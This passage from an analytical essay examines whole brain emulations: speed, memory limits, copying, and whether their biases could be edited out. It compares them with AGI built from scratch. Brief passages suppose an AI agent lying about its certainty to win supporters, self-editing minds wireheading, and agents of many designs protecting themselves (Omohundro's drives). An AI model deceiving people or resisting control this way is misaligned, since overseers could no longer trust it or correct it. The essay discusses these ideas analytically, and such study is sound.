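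In other accounts, the limit on short-term memory comes from interference between similar items, or from decay. If memories fade within seconds unless a person refreshes them, capacity is the number that can be refreshed before the first one disappears. John Lisman and Marco Idiart proposed in 1995 that each item occupies one cycle of a fast brain rhythm nested inside a slower one. If the fast rhythm runs at 40 cycles per second and the slow one at six, each slow cycle has room for six or seven items.

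Faster hardware would not raise the memory limit under any of these accounts. In an emulation running at ten times normal speed, memories would fade ten times faster, but the emulation would also refresh them ten times faster. Both brain rhythms would speed up equally, so each slow cycle would still contain the same number of fast ones. Limits due to slots, shared resources or interference don't depend on speed.

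Running faster could make some tasks harder. If somebody reads out a seven-digit phone number at one digit per second, an emulation running at ten times human speed would experience this as 70 seconds and have to remember the first digit throughout. Software that recorded the number and replayed it at a comfortable pace would help.

Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, suggests that extra parallel processing could give a digital mind "something like a greater working memory equivalent", so that it could follow more trains of thought at once. This is plausible for an artificial agent whose designers can use extra processors this way. But adding processors to an emulation does not change its simulated neurons, so enlarging its working memory would require changing the model of the brain.

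Of the ways to enlarge an emulation's memory span, only practice takes less time when the emulation runs faster. In a study published in 1980, an undergraduate who could repeat seven digits practised for about 230 hours, after which he could repeat nearly 80. He was a keen runner and had learned to store groups of digits as running times. When the experimenters switched to letters, his span fell back to about six. An emulation running at ten times human speed could fit the same practice into a day, but its new skill would presumably be just as narrow.

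### Ten bits per second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour, from typing to memorising, runs at about 10 bits per second. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits per second. The same typist slows down sharply when asked to type random characters.

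Zheng and Meister apply the method to many tasks:

| Activity | Basis of the estimate | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in 5 minutes | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 characters a second | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled pack of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
| Reading English | Studies of eye movements | 28–45 |
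| Recognising objects | Half-second glimpses | 30–50 |

Rubik's cube champions spend about as long inspecting the cube as turning it, which suggests that slow fingers are not the main limit on human speed. The senses are not the limit either, since the six million colour-sensitive cells in one eye can together transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, and behaviour uses roughly one part in a hundred million of that.

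The estimate depends heavily on what counts as information. In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), pressing a different key counts because it changes the text, but pressing the same key slightly harder does not. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that including unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates (Case Western Reserve University, *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study*, 2025).

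Zheng and Meister discuss unconscious processing mainly as a way of absorbing information over a lifetime. Their example is kittens raised among vertical stripes. If the kittens' brains adapted perfectly to seeing a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the full 180, they learned only log₂(180/40), or about two bits. This doesn't answer Sauerbrei, since a walker has to make constant small corrections to keep their balance, whether or not they learn anything. The figure of 10 bits per second is best read as a rough rate for deliberate choices, and even for those, the rates in the table vary by a factor of ten.

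The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" this speed limit. An emulation could exceed it in real time by running faster than a brain, because the limit applies to each second of brain time. At five times normal speed, an emulated typist would produce 50 bits per second of real time. It would still think about one thing at a time. Meister told the magazine that almost nothing is known about why people can't think a thousand thoughts in parallel. A thousand copies could, but each would have to share its thoughts with the others at the speed of reading or conversation.

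The rate is also a poor measure of how good the choices are. A chess player who spends 20 minutes choosing among 32 moves produces five bits, or about 0.004 bits per second. The rate would be much higher if the player moved immediately, but the player would probably lose the game.

### How fast an emulation could run

The speed of an emulation would depend on how much computing it needed, which is very uncertain. Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ arithmetic operations per second, depending on the level of detail.

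Zanichelli and colleagues considered two cases. The simpler one uses neurons much like those in Shiu's fly model. In the more complex one, each neuron has five compartments with their own ion channels, and its connections briefly weaken or strengthen with use. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the online summary of the same work (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), gives the human-scale requirement as about 10¹⁹ operations per second and 1–3 petabytes of memory (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). Neither case includes lasting changes in connection strength, so these figures leave out whatever those changes would require.

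The largest computing clusters may already have enough processing power, but moving the data is harder. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years over the past two decades, peak processing speed has grown by a factor of 3 and the speed of links between chips by a factor of 1.4. At those rates, processing speed increases about 240-fold in a decade and link speed about fivefold. Modellers can reduce the traffic by updating a connection only when a signal reaches it, but most software doesn't work that way.

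An estimate posted on an internet forum in 2026 builds on the 2025 report by including long-term learning and a price. It deserves less weight than that report because it has not been peer reviewed and a language model wrote most of the appendices that contain its calculations. By this estimate, one human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, mainly to hold the data on the brain's connections in memory. At the central figure of 20,000 chips, rented at $2 an hour each, the emulation would cost $40,000 an hour to run.

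In the same estimate, the top speed is about five times that of a person. The model advances in steps of 0.1 milliseconds of brain time, and all the chips must finish one step and exchange signals before they start the next. That leaves 100 microseconds per step at normal speed and 10 at ten times normal speed. Each chip would hold 4.3 million neurons and need about 11 microseconds for the arithmetic alone, so a machine of this size couldn't reach tenfold speed even if signals between chips took no time. Adding chips would shorten the arithmetic but raise the cost, and at a hundred times normal speed a single message across the network would take up the whole step.

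Existing simulations are much slower than a brain. The forum estimate mentions one with 86 billion simplified neurons on 14,000 chips, which ran at about 1/120 of normal speed. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) mentions a model of the cerebellum with 68 billion neurons that ran at 1/600 of normal speed. In his book *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson imagined that a typical emulation would run about a thousand times faster than a person. Better chips or a simpler adequate model of the neuron could make that possible. If emulation needs much finer detail than the 2025 report assumes, even normal speed may be out of reach.

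### Faster thought and better thought

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) treats speed and intelligence as conceptually independent, so making a system faster without changing anything else does not make it more intelligent. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, a brain's next state is f(I, x(t)). Faster hardware applies the rule f more often per second but does not change it. If its inputs arrive at the same points in its own time, the emulation thinks the same thoughts sooner, apart from some noise. For example, an emulation of one of Tversky and Kahneman's students, running at five times normal speed, would still be swayed by the wording of the disease problem, but in a fifth of the time.

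Chalmers doubts that brain emulation is an extendible method, meaning one that people can readily improve to produce more intelligent systems, because once a copy is good enough, further improvement makes it more accurate without making it more intelligent. He allows that emulations on faster hardware, or in large clusters, might help to find another method that is extendible.

Speed still helps anyone who is short of time. Sotala points out that a mind running 10% faster than its rivals gains more than a month every year. A doctor with five minutes to make a diagnosis would have 25 minutes at five times normal speed. How much the extra 20 minutes would help depends on whether further thought would correct the mistakes the doctor is likely to make.

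Limited computation probably causes some human biases. Sotala argues that it does, citing a 1998 finding by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias. But in 2008 Stanovich and West reported seven studies in which students with high scores on university entrance tests were about as susceptible to many classic biases as those with lower scores. These biases included framing effects, anchoring (being pulled towards an irrelevant number), the sunk-cost effect, and myside bias (judging evidence by whether it favours one's own view).

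Ability did help on other problems in the 2008 paper. Suppose a light flashes red 70% of the time and green 30%, at random, and a player has to predict each flash. Many people predict red about 70% of the time, which makes them right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Predicting red every time would make them right 70% of the time. The more able students were more likely to find this better strategy.

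According to Stanovich and West, to avoid a bias a person has to notice that the first answer needs checking, know a better rule, and hold back the first answer long enough to apply that rule. Cognitive ability matters most for the last step. Someone who reads only one version of the disease problem has no reason to suspect that the wording matters, however able they are and however much time they have.

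This evidence concerns differences between people over a fairly narrow range of ability. A mind with vastly more capacity might routinely reword every problem and compare its answers. A faster emulation would have time to do this but would still have its original's inclination to skip it. I therefore think the 2008 result is a reason not to expect much from speed alone, but Sotala's more general claim could still hold for some biases.

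### A very long life

An emulation running at five times normal speed would experience 100 years in 20 calendar years, and one running at Hanson's thousandfold speed would do so in about five weeks. Nobody knows how a human mind would cope with centuries of experience, because no human body has lasted that long.

Hanson predicts that emulated minds would grow inflexible with subjective age, much as large old computer programs become harder to change. They would accumulate knowledge and habits that suited their work, adapt less well when the work changed, and eventually retire in favour of younger copies.

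Bradley and Saad use Hanson's prediction in a thought experiment about Emma, an emulation assembled from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Her hardware does not age, but her performance drops drastically if the company that owns her runs her for more than a hundred subjective years without a reset. Bradley and Saad stipulate this decline for an ethical argument and cite Hanson's book for it, so the example adds no evidence for his prediction.

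Older adults tend to do worse at unfamiliar problems while keeping or improving their vocabulary. This is ambiguous evidence about how an emulation's abilities would change over a long life, because older adults have both older brain tissue and more experience. An emulation would avoid the tissue decay unless its builders chose to simulate it, but it's hard to say how much of the decline would remain.

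Artificial neural networks can become worse at learning without any physical decay. Shibhansh Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. With standard methods, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals kept the networks able to learn. These networks are not copies of a brain, and brains have their own ways of staying adaptable, so the experiment shows only that Hanson's kind of ageing is possible.

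A long-lived emulation seems unlikely to run out of storage. At 10 bits per second for 16 waking hours a day, a person takes in about 2.6 gigabytes in a century. The human brain has roughly a hundred trillion synapses, and if each stored a single bit, they would hold nearly 5,000 times as much. The calculation leaves out whatever a brain learns unconsciously, but it suggests that old habits would interfere with new ones long before the brain was full.

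Restoring an emulation to an earlier state would deal with both ageing and tiredness. Sotala describes a proposal by Carl Shulman to save an emulation while it is rested and motivated, run it until it tires, then delete it and start again from the saved state. In one imagined case, the owners of an emulation called Emma find that she does many bureaucratic tasks best when she believes she has just woken from a nap and is starting work after a nice holiday.

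But a reset also erases whatever the emulation has learned since its owners saved it. An emulation restored every morning would start each day fresh, but it would not remember the names of colleagues it had met since the save. If it learned on Friday that a supplier it had trusted on Monday was unreliable, restoring Monday's state would make it trust the supplier again. Its owners could save a new state after each important lesson, but each new state would include more of the experience that, in Hanson's view, makes a mind inflexible.

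### A thousand copies of one mind

Averaging many people's guesses often gives a better answer than asking one person, because some guess too high and others too low. An owner with a thousand copies of an emulation might hope for the same benefit.

Suppose each copy estimates how many days a project will take, with errors that have a standard deviation s. Let r be the correlation between the errors of any two copies. The variance of the sum of n estimates consists of n individual variances, each s², and n(n − 1) covariances, each rs². Dividing by n² gives the error variance of the average:

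s²[r + (1 − r)/n].

Only the second term shrinks as the number of copies grows. This table shows the standard deviation of the average error, in days, when s is 10.

| Number of estimates | Independent errors (r = 0) | r = 0.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 7.1 | 7.7 | 9.5 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 5.3 | 9.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 8.9 |

If the copies' errors correlate at 0.8, averaging the estimates of a thousand copies reduces the standard deviation of the error only from 10 days to 8.9, equivalent to using about 1.25 independent estimators. Averaging the estimates of two different people whose errors correlated at 0.2 would be more accurate.

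A constant bias is even worse, because averaging does not reduce it. If every copy predicts that projects will finish five days earlier than they do, the average prediction of a million copies is also five days too early. The formula covers only errors that vary around that bias.

The correlations in the table are invented, and nobody can measure the real correlation for emulations. Two copies just started from the same saved state and given the same information would differ only because of noise in their simulated neurons. They would become less alike as they had different experiences.

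In 2008, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested how much people gain from consulting themselves. They asked people to estimate facts such as the share of the world's airports that are in the United States, and later asked them to guess again. Averaging a person's two guesses reduced error about a tenth as much as averaging one guess with somebody else's, or about a third as much when the two guesses were three weeks apart. Copies of an emulation that had spent time apart might therefore be better advisers to each other than fresh copies, and copies of different people might be better still.

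Copies are more useful for dividing up work. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, under which n workers finish a job 1/((1 − f) + f/n) times faster than one worker if a fraction f of the work can be divided among them. If 95% of the work can be divided, a thousand copies would finish nearly 20 times faster than one, and adding more copies could never raise the speedup above 20.

Copies of an emulation would also help with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as finding the flaw in a computer program. If each copy had an independent 10% chance of finding it, 50 copies would have a 99.5% chance that at least one succeeded. But if the person they were copied from always overlooked that kind of flaw, all 50 would miss it.

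The same is true of copies of an artificial agent. A thousand instances of one language model have the same connection strengths, so averaging their answers removes the randomness in each answer but not the errors they share. Using different models helps only to the extent that their errors differ, and models trained on much the same text may well make many of the same mistakes.

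## Whether an emulation's biases could be edited out

Chalmers doubts that brain emulation is an extendible method, meaning one that can be improved to produce more intelligent minds. He compares it with human reproduction, since people who got better at conceiving babies would not have cleverer ones. Copying a brain more exactly would also stop producing cleverer emulations past a certain point. He is more hopeful about minds that people program or train, because programmers can nearly always improve a program, and a team that trained a mind could look for a better learning algorithm or train it for longer.

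People could build an emulation without understanding the brain they copy or knowing how to improve it. They would know the strength of every connection but not which connections make the person overconfident. Chalmers allows that people might still modify emulated brains enough to raise their intelligence. He also considers the idea that human minds are at a local maximum, but finds it rather implausible. If they were, small edits would only make an emulation worse, even if very different minds could be better.

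### Training and better tools

The least intrusive way to correct an emulation's biases is to teach it, as one would a person. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) ran two experiments in Pittsburgh in which people either watched a 30-minute video about three biases or played a detective game for about an hour. The game had players make decisions prone to the same biases, showed them how biased their decisions had been, and gave them practice problems.

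The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence that fits what one already believes), the fundamental attribution error (explaining behaviour by a person's character when their situation explains it), and the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than others). The second covered judging how likely something is by how typical it looks, assuming that others think as one does, and anchoring. The table shows how far average bias scores fell. In it, d is the size of the fall relative to how much people's results varied, and psychologists usually call 0.8 or more a large effect.

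| Training | Immediately afterwards | Two or three months later |
|---|---|---|
| Game, first experiment | 46% (d = 1.68) | 35% (d = 1.11) |
| Video, first experiment | 19% (d = 0.69) | 20% (d = 0.66) |
| Game, second experiment | 32% (d = 1.74) | 24% (d = 1.16) |
| Video, second experiment | 26% (d = 1.75) | 19% (d = 1.07) |

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests again. But the game also reduced confirmation bias on types of problem it had not taught. In both experiments, people who had watched the video were better than the players at recognising the biases immediately afterwards, but their own overall bias had fallen less, so knowing about a bias evidently doesn't remove it.

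*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) tested whether the first game helps people who don't know that anyone is measuring their bias. Business students in Paris had to decide whether a motor-racing team should race on a cold day, in a case modelled on the launch of the space shuttle Challenger. One graph showed the temperatures at which engines had failed, and another showed the races without a failure. Students had to compare the two to see that the engine was almost certain to fail.

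Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. That is a relative reduction of 19%, which matches the abstract on the publisher's website but not the 29% in the abstract printed with the article. The students had picked their own training dates, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. However, the gap was at least as large among students who played within three days before or after the case. Grades and admission-test scores did not predict who chose to race. Similarly, Stanovich and West found that able students are no less prone to many biases.

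Most of the trained students still made the wrong choice, and the researchers caution in PsyPost that this is a single field experiment. Other training has had narrower effects. In an experiment with 154 people, lessons used analogies to teach about ten biases, including the framing and sunk-cost effects. Four weeks later, the trained group did better only on problems that test statistical principles.

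None of this would work on a frozen emulation, because it couldn't learn. If an emulation could learn, its owner could train it once, save it and copy the result. The owner could also start every job from the state saved just after training. If emulations responded as the players in the first experiment did, this would preserve the 46% reduction instead of letting it fade to 35%, but the emulation would lose whatever it had learned since training.

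Tools can help without changing the emulation. Morewedge and colleagues mention research on fuel consumption, which many drivers misjudge when they see it in miles per gallon. Replacing a car that does 16 miles per gallon with one that does 20 saves 1.25 gallons every 100 miles. Going from 34 to 50 sounds like a bigger improvement but saves only 0.94 gallons. Drivers recognise more easily that the first replacement saves more fuel when the label gives gallons per 100 miles.

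Everything an emulation reads passes through software, so its owner could have a program convert such figures automatically, or restate every choice about lives saved as a choice about deaths. The programmer would need to know which biases to expect but wouldn't need to understand the brain. The emulation would still be just as biased when working without the program.

### Choosing whom to copy

People differ in how biased they are, so the builders could emulate somebody with relatively little bias. The emulation would be as faithful as any other, since it would accurately copy that person. The builders would need a good test of bias but no theory of where bias comes from.

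Part of any test score is luck. If a test has a reliability of 0.75, roughly that of Morewedge and colleagues' confirmation-bias scales, three-quarters of the variation in scores reflects real differences between people. A candidate who scores 3 standard deviations better than average on such a test will, on average, score only about 0.75 × 3 = 2.25 standard deviations better on a second one. The more candidates the builders test, the more likely it is that luck contributed to the best score.

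Choosing carefully whom to scan cannot remove a bias that everybody has, and the person with the least of one bias may have plenty of another. The builders would also look for other traits. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, expects the best candidates to combine productive skills with suitable values and particular views about personal identity. They would also have to volunteer for a scan that destroys the brain. These requirements may leave few people from whom to pick the least biased.

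### Simulated drugs and surgery

Shulman also suggests changing the emulation's software to imitate the effects of drugs, brain surgery or different genes. A real drug travels through the body and acts on every cell with the right receptor. An emulation's operator could imitate the drug by changing some of the numbers in the model, limit the change to one small group of cells, and undo it by restoring a saved state.

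Operators could imitate a drug's effect on an emulation only if the model contained whatever the drug acts on. Shiu's model of the fly brain, for example, has no serotonin receptors to block. A human emulation with as little chemical detail might behave much like its original and still have no setting that corresponds to an antidepressant. Its operators could change how easily neurons fire, or cut connections, but they could predict little about the results from medical experience. Even with a very detailed model, they would not know what to change to remove the framing effect, since doctors have no drug for it.

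Sotala describes a related proposal to edit out the neural effects of boredom and fatigue. An emulation that never got bored could work for longer, but boredom also makes people abandon unproductive tasks. Without it, an emulation might spend a month working on a report that nobody needs.

An emulation that edits itself also risks wireheading, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. Sotala, who warns of this danger, gives the example of an upload that tries to escape the stress of its friends dying by giving itself the delusion that they are still alive. Afterwards it may not want to be cured. Similarly, an emulation that felt bad about its poor judgement could remove the feeling without improving its judgement.

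### Testing changes on many copies

One of Shulman's proposals requires almost no understanding of the brain. Experimenters would make thousands or millions of copies of an emulation and give each one a different education or a different change to its software. They would test all the copies, use the best to build the next generation, delete the rest and repeat the process. Shulman expects most software changes to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, and a few to make them more productive. Some of the successful changes would help only copies of the same person.

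Experimenters can give the same problem to an edited copy and an unedited one that both start from the same saved state. Neither copy has seen the problem before, so apart from noise, only the edit can make their answers differ. No experiment on people, including the work of Morewedge and colleagues, allows this comparison.

Chance can still mislead the experimenters. Suppose they try a thousand edits, none of which has any effect, and the random error in their test has a standard deviation of 5 points. The best copy will on average score about 16 points above the mean. They would have to test the winning edit again on fresh copies before concluding that it worked.

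Selecting among edited copies could also favor the wrong trait. An obvious test for the framing effect is to present the disease problem both ways and compare how often a copy chooses the certain option in each version. A copy that always gambles would get a perfect score, and so would one that always chooses the certain option, even when the gamble is far better. Asking other copies to pick the best candidate would not help much, because they all share their original's blind spots.

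Testing would be very expensive at first. On the rough 2026 forum estimate described earlier, an hour of an emulation's experience costs between $8,000 and $40,000, so testing a thousand copies for an eight-hour day would cost between $64 million and $320 million. Running them all at once would take about 20 million chips, which is half the world's supply at the end of 2026 by the same estimate, and running a million copies would take 500 times the world's supply.

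In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Robin Hanson replies that the results of successful experiments may be hard to combine. If one copy has become a better lawyer and another a better engineer, there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with both improvements. The experimenters could settle for the copy with the best average, but it might be much worse at each job than the specialist in that job. Hanson also doubts that a mind's values can easily be separated from the rest of it, and expects that reshaping people into perfectly loyal team members would weaken something else, such as their mental agility. A change meant to remove a bias could have similar hidden drawbacks.

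Editing emulations also raises an ethical question. If emulations are conscious, a failed edit could make somebody mentally ill, and the experimenters would then delete that person. Shulman thinks some people would consent because they share the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that psychological continuity is what matters in survival. To them, being replaced by a copy saved last night might be no worse than forgetting an evening. But an edited copy might no longer hold that view, and it is hard to see why the original's consent should bind it.

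### Adding memory or new faculties

Sotala suggests that digital minds could design new mental modules, parts of the mind that specialise in one kind of information. One example, taken from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is a "codic cortex" for perceiving computer code. It would recognise that two differently written programs do the same thing, much as the visual system recognises a blue object as blue under both yellow and red light.

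Giving an emulation a calculator that it reads with its simulated eyes is easy. Connecting the calculator directly to its neurons would require knowing how those neurons represent numbers, and the emulation would probably need a long time to learn to use the connection. Extra memory raises the same problem, and the rest of the brain would also have to cope with its contents.

Under the divisive normalization formula, response = 100V / (1 + sum of all the values), giving an emulation more memory could make its choices less accurate. Suppose it can hold four options in mind, worth 10, 8, 5 and 5. The responses to the best two differ by 200/29 = 6.9. If an engineer doubles its memory and it considers four more options worth 5 each, the difference shrinks to 200/49 = 4.1. With the same noise as in the earlier example, a standard deviation of 10, the best option then beats the second-best in about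 61% of comparisons instead of 69%. If human choice works this way, which is disputed, the engineer would also have to reduce the noise or change the formula.

### How much an emulation could change

Sotala argues that most of the advantages of digital minds depend on how easy those minds are to understand and modify. He thinks designers could build an artificial mind to make this easy, whereas emulations may be harder to modify, especially if people learn to copy brains before they understand them. He also cites Richard Loosemore's argument that it might be impossible to derive a whole mind's behaviour from the rules its parts follow. If so, progress would depend on trying out many similar designs, much as Shulman proposes.

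In *The Age of Em*, Hanson assumes that people will find only modest improvements to emulated brains during the period he describes. He thinks this period might last only a year or two, though an emulation running a thousand times faster than a person would experience it as one or two thousand years. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes a passage that helps explain the assumption, in which Hanson compares brains to cities and economies, where the overall design matters less than a huge amount of useful detail. He adds that many human "biases" are useful adaptations to a complicated social life. If he is right, an emulation edited to remove overconfidence might make better forecasts but be worse at persuading people to act on them. When a reader objected that the works Hanson cites don't support his claims nearly so strongly, Muehlhauser agreed.

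Others expect much larger changes. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk about joint work with Shulman, Salamon describes emulation as "not a stable resting point". Some writers expect emulated people to raise their own intelligence by modifying themselves.

The 2026 forum estimate is sceptical that an emulation's biases could be edited out. Small biochemical changes already alter people's personality and thinking, and making somebody much more intelligent would be a far bigger intervention. The estimate argues that the effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changes to an artificial system whose architecture the designers control.

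An emulation would be easier to study than a living brain, because researchers could record every simulated neuron, change one and run the same moment again. They can already do this with language models, but still can't explain most of what happens inside them. This suggests that complete access would not be enough to make an emulation easy to improve. Designers who can't repair a fault in an artificial system can change the architecture and train a new one, but an emulation's engineers would have to keep most of the original brain to preserve the person.

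Whether a bias could be edited out depends largely on how many parts of the brain contribute to it. If a few settings account for most of the bias, researchers might find them by testing altered copies of the emulation, even without knowing why the changes worked. If millions of connections each contribute a tiny amount, few single changes would have an effect large enough to detect. Intelligence has hundreds of tiny genetic influences, which looks more like the second case, but nobody knows which case applies to any human bias.

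### Removing a trader's loss aversion

Suppose a bank runs an emulation of a trader who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains, and so turns down a coin flip that wins $30 or loses $20. The bank wants the emulation to weigh them equally. Its engineers know that two people with damaged amygdalae showed very little loss aversion, so they weaken the signals leaving the simulated amygdala.

One of those two people, a woman known as S.M., is among the most closely studied patients in research on fear. Justin Feinstein and colleagues reported in 2011 that she showed no fear around live snakes and spiders or in a haunted house. People had threatened her with a knife and with a gun, and the researchers suspected that she was bad at recognising and avoiding danger. Yet in a 2013 experiment she panicked when she breathed air high in carbon dioxide. So damage to the amygdala had removed some kinds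 of fear and left at least one intact. A sudden edit to an emulation might have different effects, though, because S.M.'s brain had years to adapt.

A simple model shows the engineers' problem. Let k be the strength of the amygdala's output, with k = 1 in the original. Suppose that the trader's weight on losses is 1 + k, and that their fear of a physical threat is proportional to k. The trader accepts the coin flip if

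½ × 30 − ½ × 20 × (1 + k) > 0,

which means k must be below 0.5. The bank can get the trader to accept this particular flip by removing slightly more than half of their fear. To remove the loss aversion completely, it has to set k to 0 and remove all of it.

Real amygdalae have many types of cell, and the engineers might find some that respond to financial losses but not to danger, and weaken only those. If the same cells respond to both, the engineers would have to make the change further along, where the brain combines the fear signal with the possible gain. This requires a good understanding of the circuit, which emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

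A test with coin flips would show that the edit had worked, but not whether the emulation could still recognise a frightened face or a threatening client, or whether it now took risks that could ruin the bank. If it weighed gains and losses equally, it would accept an even chance of gaining $110 million or losing $100 million, even if the bank had only $100 million, whereas the original would have refused. The engineers would need to test edited and unedited copies in a wide range of situations, including dangerous ones.

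Rare failures would be especially hard to find. Suppose the edited trader does something disastrous on one day in a thousand. It has a 97% chance of getting through a 30-day trial without incident (0.999³⁰). The engineers would have to observe edited copies for about 3,000 days in total to have a 95% chance of seeing a disaster. Some effects would also take time to develop, because a trader who no longer minds losing would learn different lessons from the same market.

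Whether the edited trader is still an emulation of the original depends on the standard. It fails Sandberg and Bostrom's strict test because it no longer follows the same rule f as the brain. It probably fails their softer test too, since the original trader's choices may vary from day to day, but not enough to make the trader indifferent to losses. It would still easily count as a level 5 emulation, since it keeps most of the trader's memories and skills and resembles no other brain more closely.

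Repeated edits are more troublesome. If each edit left 99% of the trader's dispositions unchanged, a hundred independent edits would leave about 37% unchanged. Parfit distinguished connectedness, which consists of direct links such as memories and intentions, from continuity, which needs only an overlapping chain of strong connections. Each version of the trader could be strongly connected to the one before, preserving continuity, even if the last version had little in common with the first.

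A bank that runs an emulation of a trader may not mind if editing out her biases makes the emulation decide differently than she would, as long as it trades well. But if the trader's daughter wants to know what her mother would have done with the family's savings, she should ask the unedited copy.

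## The argument that an agent built from scratch need not share human biases

The bank could avoid brain surgery by writing a trading program that weighs gains and losses equally. Sotala argues more generally that an upload would have to rid itself of the biases it inherited, whereas an artificial general intelligence (AGI) might lack them from the start. An AGI is an artificial agent that can handle as wide a range of problems as a person. A 2012 paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon similarly lists better rationality among the advantages machines could have over people.

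On this view, humans have biases because their brains evolved in conditions that have largely disappeared, because those brains have little computing power to spare, and because people need each other's support. A designer can build an agent with a different history, more computing power and no need for allies. Such an agent would lack these causes, so it need not share human biases.

### Where human biases come from

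One of Sotala's three classes of human handicaps covers biases that come from limited computation or from assumptions that no longer hold. When asked how much a company will grow in five years, people tend to answer an easier question, such as how fast it has grown so far. This often works, but it ignores reasons growth might stop. A program could use the same shortcut for its first guess and then look for such reasons every time, whereas a person has to remember to look.

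Another class, which Sotala calls human-centric biases, comes from treating every mind as a human one. People predict others' behavior partly with the brain systems that process information about themselves, and they keep thinking of God or a computer in human terms even when an experimenter tells them not to. An artificial agent would have no human self to use as a model, though Sotala accepts that it might therefore understand people badly at first.

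The remaining class of biases is socially motivated. People may believe things because the beliefs win them friends, whether or not they are true. An entrepreneur who is certain of success will attract supporters more easily than one who puts the chance at 40%. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves to deceive others better. An artificial agent that wanted supporters could lie about being certain while still estimating the chance at 40%, so it would not need to be overconfident.

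These explanations are easier to propose than to test, because nobody can rerun human evolution without one of the supposed causes. Some patterns that look like evolved biases would also make sense for a machine. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) describes error management theory, which holds that people tend to make whichever error is less harmful, even if they make it more often. Suppose stepping on a snake is 100 times as bad as jumping away from a stick. A walker should then jump whenever the chance of a snake is above 1%. If the chance is 2%, the walker will jump at 98 sticks for every two snakes.

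If a snakebite or a needless jump would harm a robot as much as it harms a person, the robot should jump away from snake-like objects just as often, even though it never evolved. But it could jump while correctly believing that the object is probably a stick, whereas a frightened person may be sure they saw a snake.

### From "need not" to "will not"

Describing one design that lacks a bias is enough to show that an agent need not have it. A few lines of code could avoid the framing effect in Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem. The program would convert every outcome into a number of people saved, subtracting any deaths from the 600 people at risk. Both versions of the problem would then give it the same figures, so the framing could not affect its choice, whatever decision rule it used.

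It's much easier to keep a bias out of a calculation than out of the steps that lead up to it, such as turning the words of a problem into numbers. A program that did this itself might read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and could then answer the two versions of the problem differently.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, defends the stronger claim that self-improving systems of almost any design will try to approximate rational economic behaviour. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk based on the paper, he compares these systems with people and animals. Natural selection tends to remove the weaknesses that an animal's competitors exploit, and markets put similar pressure on people, but neither process removes a weakness that no competitor is exploiting yet. A machine that could examine its own design would have a reason to look for every weakness in advance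 and remove it, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

*AI prediction case study 5*, a discussion of this argument on the forum LessWrong, includes the objection that people are intelligent but don't often try to become more rational. Some have even avoided it, such as the Puritan minister John Cotton, who warned that learning and wit made people fitter to serve Satan. One reply is that such attitudes probably come from peculiarities of the evolved human mind. Even if so, the example shows that an intelligent agent can lack any wish to correct itself.

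An agent that wanted to remove its biases would still have to notice them, be able to change the part of itself responsible, and judge correctly whether the change had worked. It would have to do this using only its existing judgement, and an overconfident agent might well underestimate its own faults. Omohundro's argument gives a reason to expect some very capable agents to become less biased over time, but it gives little reason to expect this of an agent that cannot modify itself, and his condition about the resources required leaves room for many biases to survive.

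A similar dispute concerns motives. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that there is no reason to expect AI systems to develop a human-like drive to dominate, because natural selection will not produce these systems. *The Selfish Machine* describes the reply that this is false reassurance, because agents with very different goals could all have reasons to protect themselves. Similar reasoning might apply to biases. If limited computing power makes a shortcut worthwhile for a person, a similar limit could make it worthwhile for a machine.

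### Why no agent can reason perfectly

An ideal reasoner would assign a probability to every combination of facts that might be true. For 300 yes-or-no facts, there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Programmers avoid listing them all by using a Bayesian network, which records only how each fact depends on the few that directly affect it. In a network about a burglar alarm, for instance, the alarm might depend on burglaries and earthquakes, while a neighbour's phone call might depend only on the alarm.

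The network saves space, but calculating with it can still take too long to be practical. In 1990 the computer scientist Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, so a method that always did it quickly could also quickly solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

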